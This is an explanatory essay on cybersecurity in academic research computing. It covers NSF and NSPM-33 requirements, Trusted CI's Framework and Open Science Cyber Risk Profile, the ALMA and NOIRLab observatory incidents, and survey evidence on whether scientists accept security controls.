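# Security practice in academic research computing and which controls scientists accept

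## Academic research computing and its security rules

Research computing consists of the computers, storage, networks and support teams that universities and public research facilities run for scientific work, separate from the office systems that handle payroll, admissions and staff email. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of this work, uses the broader term cyberinfrastructure for the shared computers, data, networks and instruments that science depends on, from supercomputers to telescopes and research ships. In the 2022 budget year, NSF spent nearly \$2 billion of its \$8.8 billion budget on building and running large and mid-sized facilities of this kind, according to *A Vision for Securing NSF's Essential Scientific Cyberinfrastructure* (Basney, Benninger and colleagues, 2023).

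All academic research computing needs protection. A security control is a technical measure or rule meant to reduce the risk of attack, such as a login step, a firewall (a filter on network traffic) or a ban on copying data. Most controls require users to do something or avoid doing something, but in research computing the people who write the rules often have no authority over the users.

### Who uses research computing

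A company can give each employee a laptop, decide what runs on it, and close the person's account the day they leave. A university can do much the same for its office staff, but its scientists work differently. A physics or climate project may have members at dozens of institutions in several countries who all need the same data and machines, and the university doesn't employ most of them. Graduate students and visitors come and go, and many connect from their own laptops, on which no security office has installed anything.

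Academic research projects depend on short grants. In EDUCAUSE Review's *Mingling at the Dance* (2016), Von Welch, a computer security specialist then at Indiana University, explained that a project has a few years to build a team and reach its goal, and is rarely large enough to hire anyone for security. Its members find plenty of security advice, he added, but much of it is contradictory. Larger facilities can hire security staff but struggle to compete on pay. Basney and colleagues put total pay for skilled technology workers in Silicon Valley at three to five times academic salaries, and sometimes far more. A facility's budget is also usually fixed, so a new security post reduces the money available for science.

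A microscope or spectrometer may depend on its maker's control software, written for a version of Windows that lost support long ago, so updating the computer would disable the instrument. Field equipment also ages. Basney and colleagues quote a 2019 National Academies report on seismic instruments, many of which had been running for 12 to 14 years with little money set aside to replace them.

A last difference is that programs at a supercomputing center, a facility that gives outside researchers time on large shared machines, usually run unattended. Users submit a job to a queue, and the machine starts it hours or days later, possibly overnight. Scripts then fetch input files and send results to another site. A control that requires someone to answer a phone prompt will stop this automated sequence.

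### Who sets the rules

Two of the four parties that can write security rules for a scientist are the campus security office and the computing facility, such as a supercomputing center. The campus office sets policy for the whole university and can disconnect a device from the network. It has less authority than a company's security office because most American universities practice shared governance, which gives faculty a formal say in university decisions, and because professors with their own grants buy and run their own equipment. A facility has firmer control over access to its own systems, since it can refuse a login to anyone who does not meet its terms. It has little control over the user's laptop or over what happens to the data after download.

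The principal investigator, who leads the project, is closest to the work and in practice decides where a laboratory keeps its data and which student gets an account. Principal investigators usually have no training in security, and they can instruct a student far more easily than they can instruct a co-investigator at another university.

As the funder, NSF has the most leverage, but for a long time it used little of it. Basney and colleagues wrote in 2023 that NSF "does not prescribe cybersecurity"; the institution that receives the money is responsible for it. They defended this arrangement on the grounds that each facility can fit its security program to its science. The final draft of NSF's *Research Infrastructure Guide* (2025) keeps the same division of labor, with NSF overseeing the institutions that build and operate the facilities it supports.

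The demands have nonetheless grown. Trusted CI, NSF's cybersecurity center, says in *SPHERE and Trusted CI Collaborate to Strengthen Research Security* (2026) that the 2025 guide contains 14 critical controls. Major facilities are bound by NSF's *Cooperative Agreement Modifications and Supplemental Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2026), which apply to new agreements and funding amendments from July 31, 2026. A facility must give NSF a written summary of its security program within 90 days of the start of an award, including the measures it will require of researchers who have access. It must report serious incidents within 24 hours of learning of them, and file a full report within seven days if an incident stops NSF-supported research. Even these terms are mild in tone, since the written summary serves as the basis of a "dialogue" between NSF and the facility, and the facility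 still chooses most of its safeguards.

In March 2025, security and technology staff from NOIRLab, the National Radio Astronomy Observatory, the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO and other facilities commented on these rules to NSF in the Research Infrastructure Security Community's *Comments on Section 5.3 of the 2025 Draft* (2025). These staff must carry out the rules and install the controls, so the views of scientists who have to work under those controls need separate evidence.

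A second set of federal rules comes from National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), a 2021 directive on protecting government-funded research from foreign interference. The University of Miami's *Cybersecurity* page lists the basic measures that the directive tells agencies to require of research organizations, including regular training, access limited to authorized users, and checks on connections to outside systems. But the 2024 guidance on implementing the directive was vague, according to *Research Cybersecurity Effective Practices and NSPM-33* (2026) from EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, and left institutions and funding agencies unsure what it would require. EDUCAUSE helped draft a set of practices to fill the gap.

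A federal rule reaches a working scientist through several intermediaries. The agency binds the university, which depends on the facility or department to carry out the rule. The facility or department depends in turn on a project leader, whose collaborators may not answer to any of them. At each step, someone has to be persuaded to follow the rule, or at least go along with it.

### What the rules protect

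Security staff protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. Confidentiality means keeping information, such as a medical researcher's file of patient genomes, from people who have no right to see it. Integrity means that data and software stay correct and that nobody alters them without authority. If an intruder shifted the readings in a temperature archive by half a degree, every climate study based on those readings would contain the error. Availability means that a system works when people need it. If a telescope is offline on the night a star explodes, astronomers cannot make that night's observations later.

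The importance of each of the three headings varies with the work. Basney and colleagues point out that a bank and a hospital rank them differently, and argue that research facilities differ from one another in the same way. Most NSF-funded research, in fields such as astronomy, physics and geology, has no legal security rules comparable to those for American health records. An observatory that publishes its data has few secrets to keep. Many scientists conclude from this that open research has no security problem at all, which Welch listed as a common misunderstanding. Two attacks on observatories show why that conclusion is wrong.

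### Two observatory shutdowns

The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA) is a group of radio antennas in the Chilean desert run by partners from Europe, North America and East Asia. Early on October 29, 2022, an attack on its computer systems forced it to stop observing and took down its public website. In its first statement, four days later, ALMA (2022) reported that it had contained the threat, that email was only partly working, and that neither the antennas nor any scientific data had been compromised. It could not estimate when work would resume. The November 18 update, which the European Southern Observatory published as *ALMA Update on the Recovery from Cyberattack* (2022), reported that staff had quickly isolated the antennas, the data archive and the correlator (the computer that combines the antennas' signals). The antennas were intact but could not be used because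 the attack had hit the communication systems and other clusters needed to operate the site.

Observations at ALMA stopped for 48 days. Staff had to rebuild the affected servers with help from security experts at the partner organizations. When ALMA (2022) announced on December 19 that observations had resumed, the website and test systems still needed repair. Basney and colleagues point out that nobody will ever know what the array might have observed in those weeks.

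The second case began on the morning of August 1, 2023, when NOIRLab, the US national center for ground-based optical and infrared astronomy, detected an incident. It suspended observations at the Gemini North telescope in Hawaii and shut down the Gemini computer systems as a precaution (NOIRLab, 2023). Gemini South, its twin in Chile, was already closed for planned engineering work and stayed closed. Eight days later, NOIRLab also disconnected the network serving its other telescopes in Chile. Astronomers could no longer observe remotely with the 4-meter Blanco telescope or the neighboring SOAR telescope, so staff on the mountain made the observations for them. Other institutions' telescopes on the same mountains, which depended on remote operation, also lost their connection, and NOIRLab staff had to go and put them into a safe state.

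Both Gemini telescopes were collecting data again by September 29, 59 days after the incident. NOIRLab (2023) announced that outside astronomers still lacked remote access to Gemini, and that Blanco and SOAR were working in restricted modes. The telescopes on Kitt Peak in Arizona were never affected.

Much of the disruption at NOIRLab came from its own response to the attack. According to NOIRLab, quick action prevented damage to the observatory, and the network in Chile went down because NOIRLab disconnected it. That may well have been the right decision, since an attacker left alone could have done worse. But for an astronomer with four nights on the Blanco telescope, the security measure meant weeks without remote access.

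Neither observatory told the public much about causes. ALMA's December announcement does not explain how the attackers got in. On August 24, 2023, NOIRLab said that a continuing investigation limited what it could share about its controls and findings, and promised more when possible, but its last update, five weeks later, did not name a cause. There are good reasons for silence while an investigation is open, but it limits what other observatories can learn. Their security officers can cite both cases as evidence that attacks happen and can interrupt science for weeks, but not to convince a skeptical colleague that a particular login step or network rule would have helped.

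Basney and colleagues report that ransomware attacks hit Michigan State University's physics and astronomy department and the University of California, San Francisco, in 2020. In these attacks, criminals lock up files and demand payment. Intruders also broke into supercomputing centers across Europe that year.

### Trusted CI

The main American effort to help facilities with security is Trusted CI, the NSF Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. *Trusted CI Experiences in Cybersecurity and Service to Open Science* (Adams et al., 2019) describes how it grew out of a series of workshops. The workshops found that NSF projects were short of security expertise, that each was diverting resources to develop its own, and that they needed access to experts more than new software. The organizers sent NSF an unsolicited proposal, which NSF funded in 2012, with Welch as founding director.

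Trusted CI's budget has grown since. NCSA's *Trusted CI collaboration receives $12.5 million renewal grant from NSF* (2019) announced a grant covering the years to 2024. In October 2024, Ockert's *Cybersecurity Center of Excellence Receives Five-year, $6M/Year Award from NSF* (2024) reported the current award of \$6 million a year through September 2029, more than double the earlier annual rate. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California took over the lead from the University of Illinois, and Sean Peisert, a computer scientist at the laboratory, is the director. Berkeley Lab counts seven member institutions and more than 547 NSF projects helped. The project count may also include projects that had little contact with the center, because an earlier count of over 500 in its strategic plan included those whose members had only attended a summit or a training event. The plan put direct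 engagements at just over two dozen.

Trusted CI advises facilities on security but cannot take responsibility for it, run their controls or respond to their incidents. Its published principle is that "cybersecurity should not dictate how science is done." Its two best-known products are the Trusted CI Framework, a guide to running a security program, and the Open Science Cyber Risk Profile, which translates scientists' worries into security risks. The strategic plan by Basney and colleagues names NOIRLab among the facilities adopting the Framework and is dated August 1, 2023, coincidentally the day of the NOIRLab incident. Adoption takes years, so the incident does not show whether the Framework works, but even a facility with a sound program can have an incident.

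Diaz-Gonzalez (2026), in *Trusted CI News and Notes*, announced that the center would also help universities meet NSPM-33's security requirements and use AI safely in research. A month later, the March issue of Diaz-Gonzalez's *Trusted CI Newsletter* (2026) carried a call for a six-month group program for organizations with \$50 million or more in federal research funding. The center held its first regional summit in Alabama in April. The May issue of Diaz-Gonzalez's *Trusted CI Newsletter* (2026) still acknowledged NSF's support.

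Basney and colleagues expect resistance to standard procedures. They argue that pilots, doctors and factory engineers took decades to move from personal craft to checklists. In their account, those who resisted nearly always meant well but did harm, and they gave in as newcomers trained in the new procedures made them look like outliers. This argument rests on the history of other trades. Evidence about scientists is needed to tell whether they will follow the same path, and the answer also depends on what counts as giving in.

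### Three senses of acceptance

Suppose a supercomputing center begins to require a code from the user's phone at every login. One user thinks the requirement is reasonable, which is approval. Another thinks it is pointless but enters the code each time, which is compliance. A third also enters the code, but then keeps the session open for a month to avoid entering it again. This is a workaround, a way of getting work done that avoids a control, usually without intending harm. Full acceptance would mean approving of the control, complying with it and not working around it, but a user may do only some of these.

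Surveys and interviews can measure whether scientists approve of security controls, provided that respondents resemble non-respondents and that support staff do not answer for the scientists. Open letters and faculty votes are also evidence of disapproval. They include detailed reasons, but they come from people angry enough to organize and cannot show how many colleagues agree.

Computer records measure compliance better than surveys do. A center's logs show who enrolled, when, and how many logins failed, and they cover users who would never fill in a survey. Once a control is compulsory, the logs are weaker evidence of whether users accept it, because a center that locks out everyone who does not enroll will record nearly complete compliance among active users, whatever they think. Records from a voluntary period are better evidence, as is any fall in use after the deadline.

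Workarounds are the hardest to measure because they tend to happen outside what the control monitors. A researcher who copies a dataset to a private laptop, for example, leaves an ordinary login record. Network measurements can catch some workarounds, such as traffic that takes an unapproved route, and reports written after a break-in sometimes reveal others. Confidential interviews and direct observation can explain why people use them. All these methods miss cases, and users have a motive to keep quiet, so a study can usually establish a minimum number of people who avoid a control but can rarely establish that nobody does.

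## Why standard security rules fit open science badly, and what Trusted CI proposes instead

Scientists may work around a control because they are careless or in a hurry, or because the control is wrong for the work. Von Welch, the founding director of Trusted CI, has argued since 2016 that controls can be wrong for the work when universities apply security rules to open science that suit other kinds of organization. Welch (2021), in *Cybersecurity for Science*, used "open science" loosely to mean research that no legal security rules govern.

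### The mission argument

Welch's case has three premises:

1. Security exists to manage risks to an organization's mission, so the right controls depend on what the organization does.
2. Open science depends mostly on integrity and availability, meaning correct data and working systems, and much less on confidentiality.
3. Confidentiality rules limit who may see data and use systems. Open science depends on sharing both, so these rules cost it a great deal and protect little.

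Strict confidentiality rules can therefore leave a project worse off. In *Mingling at the Dance (2020 Update)*, published in EDUCAUSE Review, Welch wrote that open science "benefits less—and even suffers" from strong confidentiality controls. His immediate concern was NIST SP 800-171, the US standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information, which he thought was a poor fit for some parts of a university.

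Most people agree that security should serve the mission, but a university has many. Welch quoted Andrew Korty, Indiana University's security chief, who compared universities to cities, with laboratories, dormitories, museums and sports events that all have their own needs. If Korty is right, a single set of rules will fit some parts of a campus badly, however carefully the security office writes it.

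The evidence that availability matters comes from incidents. *Open Science Cyber Risk Profile* (Peisert, Welch and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2017 attack on the University of Western Australia's Zadko telescope, just as astronomers were trying to observe the merger of two neutron stars. The main danger was missing the event, because no backup could have replaced the lost observations. The paper also reports that the ransomware attack on the University of California, San Francisco, hit COVID-19 research and that the university paid \$1.14 million.

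The claim that standard security rules burden research rests on how research teams form. Welch argued that researchers want to decide for themselves who is on the team and give those people access, regardless of who is in a university's staff directory. A rule that admits only people in the directory would keep out a foreign collaborator until somebody made an exception. The problem is plausible, but Welch gave no figures for how often it arises or how much research time it takes.

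### Controls with more than one purpose

Few controls protect only confidentiality. For example, an intruder with a stolen password can read, alter or delete a dataset, so a stronger login protects confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Matthew Kwiatkowski, chief information security officer at Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory, concluded in Help Net Security's *When open science meets real-world cybersecurity* (2026) that security teams that put availability first have less to change than they might think. Under US federal standards, the owner of a system rates how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, and the highest rating determines the starting list of controls. A system with a moderate need for integrity or availability therefore starts with the same controls as one with a moderate need for confidentiality.

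Fermilab leaves out some controls, such as encryption for its large stores of public data. Encryption prevents people from reading a disk that leaves the laboratory's possession, which is unnecessary when the data is already public. The official who authorizes Fermilab's systems has accepted this exception. The laboratory's business systems and proprietary data still get more standard protection.

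The mission argument is therefore strong against only a few controls, such as encrypting public data, banning copies and restricting who may join a project. It is much weaker against login checks, software updates and backups, which an observatory needs about as much as a bank does. A scientist who objects to a login step because the data are public is misapplying the argument.

### Secrets and neighbors

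Peisert and Welch (2017) wrote in *The Open Science Cyber Risk Profile* that open science is rarely open at all times. Raw data can mislead other researchers and the public if a team releases them unchecked. Some data contain valuable intellectual property or, as in drug trials, personal information. Even a public dataset can include details that need protection. In the final draft of its 2025 guide for facilities, NSF warns that poachers have used location data on endangered species.

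Protecting private correspondence can matter as much as protecting data. Peisert and colleagues describe a break-in at a university climate research group, in which protesters copied its email and published it shortly before a world summit on climate change. Several investigations failed to substantiate the resulting accusations of fraud, but the affair damaged public trust in climate research. Welch counts trust among open science's main needs.

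Every project has to keep its passwords secret, and a password stolen at one site can help intruders break into others. In another case, which Peisert and colleagues anonymized, intruders entered a computing cluster at one university and noticed that people from other universities used it. They used passwords captured there to break into clusters at two more universities, where they captured more passwords. Each site lost the use of its systems for several days. The intruders got back into some machines because a few users with special privileges had not changed their passwords.

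An attack on a project with nothing worth stealing can still harm others. Staff at one site were setting up a computer to control an array of sensors when an attacker guessed the computer's default password. The attacker used the computer to flood a target elsewhere with traffic, which overwhelmed the site's internet connection and cut off unrelated projects. Staff found the intruder only after the connection failed.

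Cases like this expose a gap in the mission argument, because a project that chooses controls only for its own mission can overlook harm to its neighbors. The sensor team could reasonably have decided that a half-finished controller had little to protect, since most of the damage fell on other people. Shared facilities therefore have good reason to set some minimum rules for every machine on their networks, including those that hold only public data.

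### Secrecy that scientists choose

Scientists also impose secrecy on themselves. Under an embargo, a team keeps results private until it has checked them or until an agreed release date. This prevents rivals from publishing first and taking the credit, and it gives the team time to find its mistakes.

In blinded analysis, researchers go further and hide information from themselves. Physicists may conceal a number or part of the data while they choose their methods, so that they cannot steer the analysis, even unconsciously, toward the answer they expect. In Fermilab's Muon g-2 experiment, which measures the magnetism of a subatomic particle, two people outside the team set a clock to a secret frequency. The physicists needed that frequency to calculate their final result, and learned it only after they had finished the analysis and agreed to reveal it.

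The physicists accepted a control that hid their own result from them for years. They understood what it protected, their field had developed the method, and they had a say in when the secrecy would end. So scientists who object to confidentiality rules probably don't dislike secrecy itself. But embargoes and blinding benefit the researchers who accept them, so they are weak evidence that scientists would put up with secrecy that mainly benefits someone else.

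### The Open Science Cyber Risk Profile

Trusted CI's Open Science Cyber Risk Profile is a method for working out what a project needs to protect. Security specialists developed it with particle physicists, oceanographers, genomic researchers and other scientists who ran large projects. A team starts with its assets, the things its science depends on, such as a dataset, a telescope or the project's reputation. Peisert and Welch explained that scientists know and care about their assets, whereas attackers are hard for anyone to predict and their methods change.

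In the Profile, a concern is a harmful change to an asset, such as lost data. A consequence is the effect of that change on the project, such as lost research time. An avenue of attack is a way the change could happen.

A concern about altered data applies no matter who or what altered it. In one example, a cosmic ray flips a single bit in a sensor's data and erases the record of a real event. A second copy of the data would have revealed the error, and it could also reveal tampering by an intruder.

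To show how the method works, Peisert and colleagues imagine a small project with two telescopes that track changes in the night sky. The project leader first lists the stakeholders: the team, a group of collaborators, and the institutions that house the telescopes. The leader then picks the project's assets from a catalog: embargoed data, staff computers and networks, the two telescopes with their remote controls, and a central data store. The embargoed data give the positions of small and medium-sized objects near Earth, and the team wants experts to check any discovery before it is made public.

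For each asset, the Profile has a diagram that connects concerns, consequences and avenues of attack. On the diagram for embargoed data, the leader marks lost data as the greatest worry and corrupted data as a close second. Exposure worries the leader least, since a leak "would not be the end of the world." The leader crosses out legal action, which does not apply, and adds a missing consequence, the loss of control over publication.

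The diagram also shows that the data could leak through servers. The leader then follows the possible attacks in the diagram for servers, and does the same for the other assets. The project's security lead and technology staff use the results to agree on controls, starting with those that address the worst outcomes. The team repeats the exercise at least once a year.

In this example, confidentiality ranks last even for data under embargo. That agrees with Welch's view of open science, but he helped write the example, so it illustrates his view without being independent evidence for it. A team racing a rival to a discovery might rank confidentiality first and would then choose different controls.

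A team can use the Profile to decide which losses would do the most harm. The Profile does not estimate how likely an attack is or recommend controls, so the team needs other advice to judge whether a risk justifies the cost of a control. Peisert and colleagues also tell projects to take basic precautions before they begin, such as making backups, updating software and changing default passwords. They estimate that such measures account for about 80 percent of good computer security.

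### The Trusted CI Framework

The Trusted CI Framework sets out how an organization should run its security program, while the Profile helps a team identify its risks. Welch wrote that Trusted CI began the Framework in response to NIST SP 800-171, to give the open-science parts of a campus a program that an auditor would recognize. Trusted CI calls the Framework a minimum standard and contrasts it with guidance that focuses narrowly on controls.

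The Framework groups its 16 requirements, called Musts, into four pillars. Trusted CI leaves many of the decisions under each pillar to the organization.

| Pillar | What the organization must do | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment (4 Musts) | Fit the program to its mission; account for the people and obligations involved; list and classify its information and systems | What its mission requires, and how to classify what it has |
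| Governance (6 Musts) | Involve its leaders; appoint a security lead; record who may accept risks; cover everyone with access; enforce policies; review the program | Who holds each role, and what the policies contain |
| Resources (4 Musts) | Provide adequate resources; keep a security budget; assign staff; identify outside help | How much to spend, and which risks are unacceptable |
| Controls (2 Musts) | Adopt a standard set of controls as a default; add or replace controls where the mission calls for it | Which set to adopt, unless the law imposes one, and which changes to make |

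Only two of the 16 Musts deal with controls, and neither names a specific one. An organization may replace a standard control if the alternative serves its mission better. When Fermilab decided not to encrypt public data, for example, a named official accepted a specific risk for a stated reason.

The Framework gives scientists grounds to object to a control if they can argue that another would serve the mission better. The organization must take them into account as stakeholders, but its leaders make the final decisions about priorities. The organization also decides which risks are unacceptable, so one with complacent leaders could satisfy much of the Framework on paper and still have weak controls.

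SPHERE, an NSF-funded network of computers on which researchers run security and privacy experiments, shows how the process works. *SPHERE and Trusted CI Collaborate to Strengthen Research Security* describes how SPHERE staff assessed their own program against the 16 Musts in 2024, in a group that Trusted CI guided through the Framework. The assessment supported their general approach, but they had not formally adopted a standard set of controls. In February 2026, Trusted CI staff spent a week with them in California, comparing SPHERE's practices with the CIS Critical Security Controls, a widely used list from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. SPHERE adopted that list and identified where its practices fell short. The team still has to make the improvements, and its account does not cover how they will affect researchers who use SPHERE.

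According to Trusted CI's *PY5 Annual Report*, 13 of NSF's 14 largest facilities had been through the group program, and the last was scheduled for 2025. Completing the program means that a facility has examined its security, but it does not establish that the facility is secure.

A Trusted CI newsletter reports that Cybertrack, a program that assesses local governments in Indiana, found a statistically significant correlation between following the Framework and using controls effectively. This may be only because well-run organizations tend to do both. The finding also concerns local governments rather than research organizations, and Cybertrack looks at only six of the 16 Musts.

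### JASON's advice and NSF's critical controls

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, also opposed uniform rules. NSF commissioned the group in the 2021 budget year to study security at major facilities, and NSF's *JASON Report on Facilities Cybersecurity* responds to its seven recommendations. JASON advised NSF to keep helping facilities assess their own risks but not to prescribe how they handle them. It argued that facilities are too diverse for one set of rules, and that such rules would waste resources and change too slowly to keep up with new threats.

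JASON wanted NSF to oversee security at its facilities. It recommended yearly reviews to make sure that security programs keep up with current best practice, and a senior NSF official who could balance security, scientific progress and cost at each facility. It also advised that security budgets should reflect the risk of an incident, which may have little to do with what a facility cost to build. NSF agreed with all seven recommendations and said it would continue to oversee plans tailored to each facility.

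NSF's expectations have become more specific since then. *Cybersecurity for USG Research*, by Carpenter and Avallone, listed items NSF might require in a facility's security plan, including a named standard, a detailed list of risks and an itemized budget. The final draft of the 2025 guide tells each facility to select a framework but does not specify which one. It also includes the 14 critical controls, which NSF chose after analyzing past incidents.

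Most of these controls concern technology that nearly every facility has. Administrators must use a login method that resists phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password. Facilities should keep backups that nobody can alter and test at least once a year that they can restore them. They should also divide their networks so that an attack cannot easily spread, and rehearse their response to a major incident every year. These controls look like a move toward the prescriptive approach that JASON opposed, but its point about diversity has less force here because even facilities as different as an observatory and a research ship have administrator accounts.

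The list also fits Welch's account of what open science needs. Three of the 14 controls concern backups, and none requires a facility to encrypt stored research data or limit who may read it. NSF shows a similar concern with availability in its 2026 award terms, which require a facility to report within a day any attack that disrupts its operations for more than an hour.

The guide allows exceptions where standard controls would interfere with scientific equipment. Facilities do not have to install anti-malware software on systems that cannot run it, which may include instruments and supercomputers. They can propose alternative controls to the NSF officer who oversees their award, and existing facilities can introduce the standard controls gradually.

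Scientists will notice some of these controls more than others. Backups run in the background, but the requirement for phishing-resistant multi-factor login covers all remote access, including SSH, which many researchers use to connect to supercomputers. The list also includes endpoint detection and response, software that monitors a computer for signs of attack and lets security staff act on that computer remotely. Faculty at the University of California have objected to such software as "corporate" security.

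### Lessons from practice

Trusted CI has tested its approach in engagements, in which its staff work with a research project on a particular security problem. In a talk for the Department of Energy, Welch (2021) gave two examples: a security program for a fleet of research ships and a code review of Globus Auth, a login service for research. The reviewers found no vulnerabilities but suggested ways to make the service more secure.

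Adams and colleagues, who all worked on Trusted CI, reported that during its first seven years, projects without dedicated staff or a security budget often could not carry out any of its recommendations. The center therefore began asking applicants about their budgets. A study of Department of Energy laboratories found that they spent about 0.5 percent of their total budgets on security. At that rate, a project with \$1 million would have \$5,000 for security, which does not pay for even a part-time specialist.

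Support from a project's managers mattered too. The center began requiring both sides to agree on a plan before an engagement started, and learned to delay or narrow the work when a project was busy with something else, such as the first release of its software.

Adams and colleagues separated ordinary technology from scientific equipment. Standard controls work well for email, web servers and file sharing because research projects use them much as other organizations do. Nobody has written standard practices for a one-of-a-kind instrument, so its operators have to work out the risks themselves. Because this takes time and expertise, the team advised projects to use standard controls wherever they can and do their own risk analysis only for the rest. NSF's critical controls, which include exceptions for instruments and supercomputers, are divided in much the same way.

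Adams and colleagues also found that campus security offices tend to understand security that follows legal rules. A project with medical records or Social Security numbers will probably find usable campus policies and systems. A large physics collaboration across many universities probably will not, because campuses are generally not equipped to run a complete security program for one. This may help explain why scientists without sensitive data face rules designed for it.

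Projects were reluctant to discuss security incidents, often out of embarrassment. The center sometimes published just a short summary of an engagement and gave the full report only to the project. Adams and colleagues saw this reluctance ease over the years as people came to trust one another.

Welch drew on the same work in a 2016 article for EDUCAUSE Review, which advised security staff to listen to scientists' worries about their research before talking about security, because the two groups describe the same problems in different words. He also recommended giving advice in small pieces, starting with the actions that achieve the most in the least time.

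These lessons are useful, but they come from people describing their own work. The center mostly worked with projects that had asked for help, which were probably more open to security than others. It measured its effect largely by having projects fill in a questionnaire at the end of an engagement and by following up later. Adams and colleagues admitted that they were still looking for good measures.

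Kwiatkowski's account of Fermilab has the same limitation. In his experience, scientists who design a system without security staff usually produce excellent science with "very risky implementations." When the two groups work together from the start, he said, the science is just as good and security adds almost no measurable burden. He gave no measurements, and a scientist at the laboratory might judge that burden differently.

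Openness creates some work for Fermilab's security staff. Help Net Security reports that about once a month, a member of the public warns the laboratory that it is leaking data, when it has deliberately released the data and labeled them public. Vetting visiting researchers takes more effort. A physics experiment may collect and analyze data for five to ten years, and early-career scientists often change institutions during that time. Fermilab has to vet them again after every move. Kwiatkowski called this task daunting for the laboratory but did not mention how long the researchers have to wait.

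## What scientists and support staff say in surveys

Most of the evidence so far about how scientists respond to security comes from the people who provide that security. Surveys and interviews could correct for this, but in research computing they have often reached more support staff than working scientists, and they have rarely included questions about whether a control gets in the way of research.

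### The 2020 survey on trustworthy data

In April and May 2020, the Trustworthy Data Working Group, a collaboration between Trusted CI and several partner organizations, asked people who handle scientific data what they meant by trustworthy data, what worried them and which tools they used. The survey received 111 responses over 40 days (Adams, Avila and colleagues, 2020, *Scientific Data Security Concerns and Practices*).

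Working scientists were a minority of respondents. People could choose several roles, so the groups overlap, but 39 percent described themselves as users of scientific data and 31 percent as creators of it. Most respondents worked in support, running computing systems or helping researchers use them, and 20 percent were cybersecurity staff. The word "professor" appeared in 14 of 108 job titles.

The working group sorted the written answers by theme. The most common worry, raised by 44 people, was that bad data would lead to wrong scientific conclusions. The second most common, raised by 27, was harm to the reputation of a scientist or institution. Fifteen people mentioned lost funding, and only three complained that restrictions were too cumbersome.

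Respondents wrote much more about damage to their science than about attackers. One person mentioned insiders, and the working group counted no comments about outside threats. That fits the Open Science Cyber Risk Profile, which starts from assets rather than attackers. But one question was directly about the consequences of untrustworthy data and none were about attackers, which partly explains the pattern.

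Respondents were open to doing more. Asked whether they would apply additional tools if given guidance, resources or support, 58 said yes, 46 said maybe and 7 said no. The question was about voluntary tools that come with help, so a scientist could answer yes and still object to a compulsory control that comes without help. Several people attached conditions in their written answers, mostly about time, money and ease of use. One wanted software that checks the security of a device without limiting the user's control over it.

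Another respondent asked for a free or cheap "friendly" audit to find easy improvements, with the results for the project's own use, "not to rat us out to funding agencies." This is only one comment, but it matches the embarrassment that Trusted CI encountered when it asked projects about past incidents. It also points to a difficulty for NSF, whose 2026 award terms require facilities to report on their security. Projects may want to reveal less to an inspector if the funder will learn more from the inspection.

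Seventy-one percent of respondents were confident that their data were trustworthy, and only 5 percent expressed doubt. Some could not imagine anyone trying to corrupt their data. People have little reason to accept inconvenient controls if they see little risk to their data. The working group quoted a complaint that two-step logins, firewalls and VPNs (encrypted connections into a private network) "make it almost impossible to work outside of my office." The pandemic had closed most university offices at the time.

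### Why three complaints prove little

Adams and colleagues suggested that the small number of complaints might indicate "a level of comfort or acceptance." They were right to be tentative, because the working group never asked whether security controls interfered with anyone's work. Respondents had to raise the subject themselves, either when answering questions about the importance of good data, the consequences of bad data or the need for new tools, or in a final box for anything else, which only 34 people used. At least three respondents, therefore, found restrictions cumbersome.

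The survey questions were also about whether scientific data are accurate and unaltered, so a biologist who resented monitoring software on a laptop, or a rule against installing programs, would have had little opportunity to mention it.

Recruitment narrowed the sample further. The working group advertised the survey on Trusted CI's blog, mailing list and Twitter feed, and on lists for campus computing staff, research data specialists and people who run shared scientific infrastructure. Scientists who avoid the campus computing service or have never heard of Trusted CI were unlikely to see the invitation, and those who replied were interested enough in data security to fill in a questionnaire about it.

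Many respondents also run the controls that others have to use. A network engineer who maintains a firewall has less reason to call it cumbersome than a chemist whose instrument cannot send data through it. Support staff have their own complaints, but these may be about different things. One respondent who managed servers wrote that security requirements were making the work "prohibitively expensive."

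Simple mistakes could also make a count as small as three unreliable. Ten respondents disagreed with the statement that protecting the trustworthiness of data is important. After reading their written answers, the working group concluded that nine of the ten had marked the wrong end of the scale.

Dissatisfied researchers may have moved their work elsewhere, and a researcher who already keeps data in a private cloud account has little reason to complain about the university's storage rules. One director of research computing predicted in the survey that if funding for shared systems fell, researchers would turn to other systems that might not be secure. Van Acken, Gadellaa and colleagues (2023), in *Poster*, studied "shadow IT" (technology that staff use without approval) in higher education and found that cloud services and software that people had obtained for themselves were common.

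The silence of the other 108 respondents is weak evidence of whether they were happy or unhappy. The survey is also old. It closed seven months before January 2021, when the White House issued NSPM-33, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *FDP/EDUCAUSE Research Cybersecurity Program Effective Practices* (2026). Scientists who had no objection to the rules in 2020 might object to the rules in 2026.

### Ignorance that looks like resistance

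Some researchers break security rules because they do not know the rules apply to them. Purdue University studied this in a survey on controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is government information that is not secret but that people must protect under law or government policy. It can include export-controlled engineering data, health information and a company's proprietary results. As of April 2020, it had 125 categories.

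*Managing Controlled Unclassified Information in Research Institutions* (Yang, Smith and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that had collected about 189 valid responses by March 2020. Faculty or research staff made up 43 percent of the sample and graduate students 45 percent, which is much closer to the research workforce than the trustworthy-data survey's sample. Only 7.4 percent of respondents were confident in their knowledge of controlled unclassified information (CUI), while 60.9 percent said they knew nothing about it. Seniority made little difference, as 67 percent of faculty, research staff and technology administrators were not confident about CUI, and 72.6 percent of the group made up mostly of students said they knew little about it.

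Many of these people may never need to know about CUI. Only 28 respondents had worked on a project involving it, and an astronomer who uses public data can safely ignore it. It is more worrying that 46 percent were not sure whether CUI rules affected their own research.

Suppose an engineer receives test data from a defense contractor and, without considering the rules for CUI, puts them in the laboratory's usual shared folder. If the data are CUI, the security office will find a violation and may wrongly conclude that the engineer ignored the rules. The violation is no evidence of what the engineer thinks of them. A clear notice at the start of the project might have prevented it, but would do little for a colleague who knows the rules and has decided that they are not worth the trouble.

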